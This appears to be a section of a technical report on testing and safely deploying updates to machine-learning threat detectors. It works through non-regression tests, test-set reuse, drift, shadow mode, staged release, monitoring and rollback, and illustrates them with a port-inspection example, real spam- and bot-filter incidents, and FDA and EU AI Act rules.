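Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built these calculations into a tool. Continuous integration is the software practice of running automatic tests whenever a developer submits a change. Their basic formula for measuring accuracy to within ε, with a chance δ of failure, is

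$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For one percentage point and 99.99% reliability, this gives about 46,000 labelled cases. Halving ε quadruples the number.

They considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because engineers who need two seconds per label can produce that many in a few working days. A port inspector who has to open a container for each label would need two and a half years to produce 46,000 labels at 50 containers a day.

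Labelling only the cases on which two versions disagree greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If the versions disagree on at most 10% of cases, Renggli and colleagues need 2,188 labels per update to compare the versions' accuracy to within one percentage point. The port gets some of these labels without extra inspections, because inspectors already open every container that the version in service flags and so find out whether the candidate was right to clear it. They need extra inspections only for containers that the candidate alone flags.

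In *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), the number of labels the operator needs grows with (ρ/ε)², where ρ is the share of cases on which the two versions disagree and ε is the largest loss the operator will tolerate. Halving the disagreement rate therefore cuts the number of labels to a quarter. The loss can't exceed ρ, so when ρ is below ε the operator needs no labels.

Balachandran tried this on 785 pairs of old and new models. Of the harmless updates, 56% passed without any labels. Those that needed labels took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the auditor labelled cases at random. The operator can also check the results continuously and stop as soon as they are clear, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

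But when threats are rare, a candidate can miss many of them and still rarely disagree with the version in service. Suppose the two versions disagree on 0.005% of the port's traffic, or 50 containers a year. If all 50 are harmful and the candidate clears them, it misses 50 containers that the version in service catches, which is half of the year's 100 harmful containers. The port can use the label-free check for its false alarm rate, but it has to test the missed alarm rate on harmful cases.

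### A margin for each error rate

Universal stability requires that neither error rate rises, so the operator has to test each one separately. An exact test of "no worse" is too strict in practice. If a candidate lowers the false alarm rate and leaves the missed alarm rate unchanged, no amount of data can rule out a slight increase in the missed alarm rate, unless the two versions agree on every harmful case. The operator therefore has to allow a small margin and test whether the candidate is worse by more than that.

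A common mistake is to install a candidate because a test found no significant harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how misleading such a result can be. Suppose a candidate truly catches 20 percentage points fewer threats, the permitted loss is 5 points, and the estimate has a standard error of 10 points, as it might with about 20 harmful cases. A rule that rejects the candidate only if the harm is significant will install it 56% of the time. A rule that requires evidence that the loss is within the permitted 5 points will install it less than 0.1% of the time. Having less data makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder.

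In a simulation with 32 groups of test cases, a candidate that broke the limit in one group passed the "no significant harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and the stricter rule in 2.6%. The first rule did so badly partly because it corrected for running 32 tests. This correction normally prevents false discoveries, but here a discovery was a finding of harm, so the correction made harm easier to miss.

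The stricter rule, which requires a candidate to pass tests on both error rates, needs no such correction, so the operator can run each test at the full 5%. A candidate with an unacceptable missed alarm rate gets through only if the missed alarm test fails to catch it, and the chance of that is at most 5%, whatever the result of the other test. However, requiring both tests rejects more good candidates than requiring only one. If each test passes a good candidate 80% of the time and the results are independent, the candidate passes both only 64% of the time.

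How many cases a margin requires can be estimated from the disagreement rate. If the versions are equally good, a test at α = 5% with an 80% chance of passing needs about

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,\rho}{\varepsilon^2}$$

cases of the relevant kind. Suppose the port's two versions disagree on 0.2% of normal containers, and the margin for false alarms is 0.05 points. The test needs about 50,000 normal containers, or 18 days of traffic, and inspectors have to check only about 100 disagreements.

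Missed alarms are harder to test for. If the versions disagree on 5% of harmful containers and the margin is one point, the test needs about 3,100 harmful containers, which is 31 years' worth. With a margin of 5 points it still needs about 124, more than the port receives in a year. The port also doesn't know which harmful containers it missed, so it would have to rely on a stored collection of known threats or on test shipments of its own.

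Zhang and colleagues keep the old version when the evidence is too weak. In their experiments with real images of digits, this happened in every run, even when the candidates had improved average accuracy, so the models in service never improved.

### Using the same test cases again

Since known threats are scarce, an operator will want to test update after update on the same collection. This is risky even if nobody trains on the collection, because developers see which changes pass and can keep those that happen to suit its particular cases. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme example, a candidate that gives the right answer on every stored case and a false positive on everything else.

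Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who learns only whether each change passed. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, adjusting irrelevant parts of the model and going further in any direction that passed. With an uncorrected limit of 10% for each test, at least one harmful change passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests suggested that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, while it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

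One correction is to allow for every possible history of results. After 32 tests with a yes-or-no answer, there are 2³² possible histories, and Renggli and colleagues divide the accepted risk δ by that number. The number of test cases needed depends only on the logarithm of δ, so the test set remains feasible. For one-point precision and 99.99% reliability, 32 tests need about 63,000 cases if developers never see the results and 157,000 if they see each one.

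Another option is to replace the test set as soon as a candidate passes. Until then, developers have seen only failures, so only one sequence of past results is possible at each stage and 63,000 cases are enough. The replaced set can become training data, as in the procedure of Viering and colleagues. This option suits an operator whose candidates seldom pass, but it uses up a collection of rare threats quickly.

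Feng, Pennello and colleagues made later tests easier to pass by recycling the error budget. Whenever a candidate passes, its test's share of the budget goes to later tests. In a simulation where retraining usually helped, a simple correction for all possible histories approved two of 15 possible updates on average, while the recycling methods approved between 4.5 and 5.5. All of these methods kept the chance of approving any unacceptable change to about 10% in the earlier simulation with the overfitting developer.

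Choosing the best of many candidates on the test data causes a similar problem within a single update, because the candidate with the best score is often just the luckiest. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 harmful candidates the same test without correcting for the number of candidates, and at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the accepted risk of a wrong pass among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

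Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often approved updates failed to improve a model, using five collections of classification tasks, some artificial and some real. When any gain on the validation data was enough for approval, 12.5% to 25.6% of approved updates brought no improvement on separate data or made the model worse. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with validation gains of half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% among those with gains above two points.

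Sunaryono's remedy is to divide the labelled data into three parts, choose a candidate using two and test it on the third, then repeat this until each part has been used for testing. The update goes ahead only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less without extra labels. But it does so mostly by rejecting small gains, and a detector that is already good may have only small gains left to make.

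### Small losses that add up

A margin that is harmless for one update can add up to a serious loss over many. Suppose the port tests an update every week and allows the false alarm rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points each time. After 52 updates, the rate could have risen from 0.4% to 3.0%. Inspectors would then open about 30,000 innocent containers a year instead of 4,000, even though every update had passed its test.

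Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for a gradual decline in quality that can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same effect in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). In their simulations, an update was acceptable if neither error rate rose by more than 5 points and at least one fell. They compared several policies that differed in which earlier versions a candidate had to match.

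In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one error rate and 1.25 points better on the other, and the rate that got worse alternated between updates. Each update met the definition on its own, but two in a row made both rates worse. In the second simulation, the candidates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the final false alarm and missed alarm rates.

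| Candidate must match | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 28.1%, 28.5% | 19.9%, 19.9% |
| The first version | 22.2%, 22.1% | 25.1%, 25.1% |
| Every earlier approved version | 21.9%, 22.2% | 20.1%, 20.1% |
| (No updates allowed) | 21.3%, 21.2% | 30.3%, 30.3% |

Comparing only with the last approved version let both rates rise by about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented that, but in the second simulation it let the detector lose much of its earlier gains. Comparing with every earlier approved version worked well in both. The port could do this by keeping each approved version and running them all on the test cases.

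Stricter policies take longer to approve real improvements. In another simulation, every candidate was 4 points better than the last approved version. All the policies ended up at about the same level, but the strictest ones got there more slowly. Feng, Emerson and Simon also found that keeping to a fixed error budget forever would hold back many good updates. They instead limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 periods, so a long-running detector could still occasionally make a bad update.

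All these tests depend on future cases resembling the test cases. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for limiting errors over many updates lose their guarantee when the source of the data changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a severe example, in which each candidate was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The policy that compared candidates with every earlier approved version ended with both error rates at about 37%, whereas keeping the original version would have given about 23%. They advised checking that the ranking of versions stays reasonably constant before relying on such a policy. They also suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic tests used for the updates in between.

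## Running unattended between maintenance checks

A version that has passed its tests may run for weeks before anyone reviews it again. If it keeps learning during that time, practical stability requires both its error rates to stay under their limits until the next check. The operator has to decide how long it can run between checks and how to limit the damage if an error rate starts to rise before the next one.

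### How long the interval can be

Jändel and colleagues take the maintenance period as given. An operator can instead work backwards from the error limits to find a safe period. Let *U* be the highest false alarm rate consistent with the latest measurement, *g* the most that one new example is expected to add to the rate, *r* the maximum number of examples a day, and *L* the number of days before the operator learns which alarms were false. Then

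$$\text{days between checks} \le \frac{T_{false}-U}{g\,r} - L.$$

Suppose the port's limit on the false-alarm rate is 1%, and its detector raised 40 false alarms on 10,000 innocent containers. The measured rate is 0.4%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 0.52%, which leaves a margin of 0.48 percentage points. If 1,000 new examples raise the rate by at most 0.2 points, the margin covers 2,400 examples, or 48 days at 50 a day.

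The delay shortens this period. If inspection results take 14 days to reach the operator, the measurement describes the detector as it was 14 days ago, and the detector may have learned from 700 more examples since. That leaves 1,700 examples, or 34 days, of unattended learning. With a delay of 48 days, the operator could not leave the detector to learn unattended.

The hardest number to find is *g*. For many learners, including the nearest-neighbour rule, there is no useful upper limit on it. A certificate against poisoning can provide a limit under its own assumptions. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on past experience or keep the deployed detector from learning between tested releases.

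Counting examples is also safer than counting days. If a customs campaign doubles the number of labelled containers to 100 a day, the port reaches 1,700 examples in 17 days. A simple safeguard is to have learning stop automatically after 1,700 examples, whatever the date.

Missed threats usually leave a smaller margin and take longer to confirm. Suppose the limit is 15%, and the detector misses 20 of 200 stored threats, or 10%. The true rate could be about 14%, so the margin is less than one percentage point. The port may learn about a real miss only months later, when police find the goods elsewhere, and it never learns about many others. Testing the current version on stored threats avoids this delay, but it shows only how well the detector handles old threats.

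### When the cases change

A detector that learns nothing new also gets worse if the cases it sees drift away from its training data. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of drift in malware. New families appear or become more common, and existing families change as their developers write variants or disguise the code. Harmless software also changes, for example when Android's programming interface changes.

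Drift reduces the margin even on days when no training examples arrive. If drift adds 0.002 points a day to the port's false alarm rate, on top of the 0.01 points from learning, the safe interval falls from 34 days to 26.

It also makes "never worse" ambiguous. Suppose a malware scanner missed 10% of threats in January. In June, the January version misses 16% of current threats and a retrained version misses 13%. The change since January has two parts:

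$$\underbrace{13-10}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{(13-16)}_{\text{effect of the update}} + \underbrace{(16-10)}_{\text{effect of drift}}.$$

Since January, drift has raised the scanner's miss rate by 6 points and the update has lowered it by 3. The miss rate is therefore 3 points higher than it was in January, but it would be 6 points higher without the update.

The operator can judge the update alone by running both versions on today's cases. But drift makes the old version easier to beat. If the limit for missed alarms is 12%, the retrained scanner does better than the old one and still violates practical stability. The comparison can also overstate the candidate's advantage if attackers have spent months learning to evade the version in service. Part of that advantage may disappear after release, once attackers have had a chance to learn to evade the candidate too. Today's cases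 may also contain none of the older threats that the candidate has stopped detecting.

A fixed test set keeps the standard constant but omits anything that appeared after it was collected. In *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection*, Means gives an example from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its detector scores each web request by how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated program. The company found that the detector poorly scored requests that used HTTP/3, a new version of the web's main protocol. The training data had contained no such requests, and a test set of the same age would not have revealed the problem.

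The next model was more than 3.5 times as accurate as the old one on HTTP/3 traffic. If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, the old model must have been right less than 29% of the time.

A fixed set can also make a useful change look harmful. A scanner that stops looking for an extinct malware family avoids some false alarms, but it scores worse on a set with many samples of that family. Operators therefore need both comparisons. Keeping one early version running silently on current cases also helps, because the rise in its error rates measures drift separately from the effects of learning.

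### When retraining helps

TESSERACT, the paper behind one of the Android collections described earlier, measured how quickly detectors decay without updates. It trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. Over those 24 months, the average F1 score was about 0.58 for the Drebin detector and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Published scores for Android detectors had been as high as 0.99, partly because many researchers had trained on apps newer than some of the ones they tested.

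*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) compares detectors with and without updates on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers described each app with static features, which list what it declares, such as the permissions it requests, and dynamic features, which count the system calls it makes while running. They ran the apps on real devices and on an emulator, and tested seven types of classifier.

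In the version without updates, each classifier learned from a single year of apps and then judged later years. In the main alternative, called expanding-window retraining, it learned from all years up to a given point. Two further tests used a smaller sample from all past years or only the latest three years. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Features | No updates | All past data | Smaller sample of past data | Last three years |
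|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, real devices | 86.1% | 87.4% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| Static, emulator | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Dynamic, real devices | 78.2% | 69.3% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| Dynamic, emulator | 74.3% | 60.5% | 53.9% | 63.4% |

With static features, retraining on all past data helped a little. On real devices, retraining on a smaller sample, the same size as the training set used without updates, added 0.4 points. Because the sizes matched, that gain shows the effect of covering more years. Using all the data added another 0.9 points.

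With dynamic features, every form of retraining made the classifiers worse, by 9 to 20 points. These figures contradict the study's discussion, which describes retraining as a consistent improvement. The discussion also suggests that old apps can dilute what a classifier learns about recent ones. But classifiers trained on only the last three years also did worse than those trained on a single year, so old data can't be the whole explanation.

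Retraining also had mixed effects on resistance to evasion. The researchers made small changes to the apps' static features to try to fool the classifiers. On real devices, these changes reversed 18.2% of correct verdicts without updates and 23.6% after retraining on all past data. Accuracy under attack still rose slightly with retraining, from 59.6% to 61.5%. The researchers changed only the numbers that describe an app, so a working app with those features may not exist.

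The result for dynamic features differs from the quarterly Android experiments by Ghiani and co-authors, where the detector trained on all past data caught the most malware on one collection. An operator therefore can't assume that scheduled retraining will improve the detector, even when drift is clearly making the current version worse.

Retraining also needs labels, and analysts can check only a few of the unusual files that arrive. He et al. built a system that asks analysts for more information about each file. Besides naming the malware family, an analyst can correct the system's description of what the file does, such as giving an attacker remote control. With 10 files to analyse, the system raised the F1 score by 168% compared with ordinary retraining, but with 100 files the gain was only 6%. These results are for sorting malware into families, and detecting malware may need less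 detailed information.

### Running the candidate silently

After a candidate passes its offline tests, the operator can run it on live cases while the version in service still makes every decision. In *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots*, Shah and Tatoris describe this step, called shadow mode, at Cloudflare. The company logs the scores that a new model gives to live traffic and compares them across browsers, devices and types of bot.

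At the port, running the candidate detector for a week without acting on its alarms would show how many containers it would have sent to inspection, without delaying any shipments. Inspectors would still need to open some of the containers that only the candidate flagged to learn whether the extra alarms are genuine.

Labels are easier to get for bot detectors, because a website can give suspicious visitors a challenge such as a CAPTCHA. A visitor who solves it is probably human, so a high solve rate suggests many false alarms. But a candidate version running silently can't challenge anyone, so the results cover only visitors that the deployed version challenged.

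Challenges can also leave whole groups of legitimate users out of the training data. Many mobile apps can't display a CAPTCHA, so the people using them seldom appeared among Cloudflare's examples of human traffic. For one customer, earlier models wrongly flagged 28.7% to 40.7% of certain unusual requests from mobile apps. Shah and Tatoris report that the rate fell to nearly zero after Cloudflare found other ways to identify legitimate app traffic and added that traffic to the training data.

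In 2022, Cloudflare required a new model to improve on a majority of its test datasets before deployment, which allowed it to get worse on the rest. The company's newest detector, launched on 31 August 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026), retrains continuously on live traffic. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* describes a stricter requirement for this detector, that every update must prove at least as good as the version it replaces on measures that include precision and recall (the share of bots caught).

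That is close to universal stability applied to each release, although precision depends on the base rate as well as the detector. The comparison is fair if both versions score the same traffic, because the base rate is then the same for both. If the company compared this week's precision with last week's, a surge of bots could hide a rise in the false alarm rate. Pope gives no error rates, so we can't tell how well the condition works.

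### Releasing it in stages

Running the candidate silently doesn't show how people respond to its verdicts. The operator can find out at limited risk by letting the candidate make a small share of real decisions. In 2022, Cloudflare started with customers on the free plan, then added those on a basic paid service, then volunteers among its larger customers, and finally everyone.

Suppose the port's candidate has a false alarm rate of 0.9%, compared with 0.4% for the version in service. Over a week, inspectors would open about 96 more innocent containers than usual if the candidate handled all the traffic, and about 10 more if it handled a tenth.

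A tenth of a week's traffic is also enough to detect most candidates this bad. The operator would expect about 8 false alarms from a candidate that matches the old version and 17 from the bad one. A rule that stops the release at 14 false alarms would catch the bad candidate about 80% of the time and stop one as good as the old version about 3% of the time.

The same week would provide almost no evidence about missed alarms, because a tenth of the traffic contains, on average, only one harmful container every five weeks. Even a candidate that missed every harmful container would probably get through the stage without a recorded miss.

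Staged release also takes time, which is a serious drawback when threats change quickly. Pope describes attackers who adapt within days while the defenders' next model is months away. Shorter stages allow the candidate to stop new threats sooner, but they leave the operator fewer cases for spotting a fault.

### Watching the alarm rate

Once the new version is in full service, the operator can monitor false alarms without any labels, as long as threats are rare. With π as the base rate, the share of cases that raise an alarm is

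$$\pi(1-P_{missed}) + (1-\pi)P_{false} \approx P_{false}.$$

The port handles about 2,740 containers a day and raises about 11 alarms, nearly all of them false. Suppose the system sounds a warning on any day with at least 25 alarms. If daily traffic is steady, chance alone would trigger the warning about once in ten years. A rise in the false alarm rate to 0.9% would trigger it within about two days on average, and a rise to 3%, or about 80 alarms a day, would almost certainly trigger it on the first day.

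But if the detector stopped catching threats, there would be only one fewer alarm every four days, and nobody would notice. To monitor missed threats, the port has to send test containers through the system or compare the detector with an independent source of alarms. Cloudflare had such a source for HTTP/3 traffic, where separate hand-written rules still caught bots that its model scored wrongly.

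The overall alarm rate is harder to interpret on a website, because an attack may multiply the number of bots within minutes. Means describes how Cloudflare handles this by watching groups of traffic where the right answer is mostly known, such as home internet connections, whose users are mostly human. If the alarm rate rises in one of these groups, the detector is probably at fault. A port could watch shippers with long, clean records in the same way, but smugglers would then have a reason to use those shippers.

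### Going back and standing still

When monitoring shows a fault, restoring the previous version is usually the fastest remedy. The operator can automate this, as in Kloft and Laskov's design. The old version has to be ready to run, with any settings and data formats it needs.

Restoring an earlier version of the model may not be enough. If the bad version learned its mistake from particular examples and those examples stay in the training set, the next retraining may produce the same mistake. The operator therefore has to pause learning until someone finds the cause. Restoring the model also doesn't reverse the bad version's decisions, so someone still has to release the messages that a faulty filter quarantined.

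Freezing the detector removes the risk from learning but leaves drift. In the port example, drift alone would use up the false alarm margin in 240 days. After subtracting the 14-day delay, the operator could leave a frozen detector unattended for 226 days, compared with 26 for one that keeps learning. This assumes slow, steady drift, but a new kind of case can appear instead, as HTTP/3 did.

Some customers can choose whether to freeze their model. In its documentation, Cloudflare encourages its largest customers to turn on automatic model updates but lets them stay on an older model. When a customer on an older model turns updates on, scores change at once. A long freeze can therefore end in one large update instead of several small ones, which makes faults harder to trace because many things change together.

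### Recorded failures

Microsoft's email service had two surges of false alarms within ten days in spring 2025, both involving a machine-learning model. The first affected messages with links to Adobe, whose cloud service people use to share documents. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, it lasted about 50 hours, from the morning of 22 April to the morning of 24 April. Microsoft said the legitimate messages resembled those used in spam attacks. This explanation does not establish whether the model had changed or spammers had started to imitate Adobe. Microsoft fixed the problem by reprocessing the affected links.

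The false alarms also caused a leak. Microsoft's security software was flagging Adobe document links as malicious, so people uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files to ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files. The files contained confidential data from hundreds of companies, and ANY.RUN then made the analyses private. Counting only the effort of checking each false alarm would have left out this damage.

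The day after that incident ended, the filter began to mark mail from Gmail accounts as spam. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's notices, still listed the problem on the morning of 1 May. Borncity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft ended it that day, about six days after it began, by restoring the previous version of the model. Since the old version worked, the cause was very probably a change to the model. During the incident, administrators could write rules to let the messages through. A monitor that counted spam verdicts separately for each large mail provider might have revealed the fault much sooner.

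Cloudflare's staged release worked better. A few years before 2024, an update to its bot detection wrongly flagged legitimate visitors. According to Means, performance on home connections dropped in one group of data centres after another, in the same order as a software release. Engineers reversed the release before it reached most of the data centres. It isn't clear whether the update included a retrained model or only new software around the existing one.

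All three cases are surges of false alarms, perhaps only because surges of misses are reported less often. People complain when their mail disappears, but few report a spam message as evidence of a faulty update, and when a detector misses a smuggler, nobody knows there is anything to report.

Filters can fail in similar ways without any learning. From 5 to 12 February 2026, Microsoft's email service quarantined legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) preliminarily attributes the problem to an updated rule about web links. The incident lasted longer than either 2025 incident, although a written rule should be easier to inspect than a learned model.

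On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that lists the features used by Cloudflare's bot model. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, the company sends out a new version of this file every few minutes to react quickly to new bots. The oversized file caused widespread error pages on Cloudflare's newer systems. Its older systems gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many people. Engineers stopped producing new files and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the failures began.

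The model had not changed, but the file reached the whole network without the staged release that new models went through. The security company CrowdStrike had a similar failure in July 2024, when a faulty configuration file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Google (2026) reported that a backend fault overloaded Gmail's spam checks for nearly five hours in January 2026. Operators therefore need to apply the same safeguards to rules, settings and input files as to newly trained models.

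### What regulators ask

American law lets a medical device maker get future changes authorised in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application for the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one.

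Such a plan resembles practical stability more than universal stability. Each update must meet performance criteria the maker has committed to, but neither error rate has to improve or stay constant unless the plan requires it. Writing the plan also means choosing the test data, the limits and the response to a failed update before there is pressure to release a particular version. A change outside the plan may need a new review, so the plan doesn't let a device adapt freely to whatever its data contain.

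The EU AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. Providers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from, and take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. Many detectors discussed here, such as ordinary spam filters, fall outside the high-risk category.

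A port would create such a loop if it labeled every container its detector cleared as "innocent" and trained the detector on those records. At a missed alarm rate of 10%, ten harmful containers a year would enter the training data with the wrong label. The next version would learn to clear similar containers with more confidence, and its own misses would then strengthen the mistake.

Random inspections, the usual way to break a feedback loop, work poorly when threats are this rare. If inspectors opened 1,000 randomly chosen cleared containers a year, they would find one of the ten missed threats about once a century. The port would do better to train the detector only on containers that someone has opened, and to correct for the selection bias that arises because the detector chose most of them.
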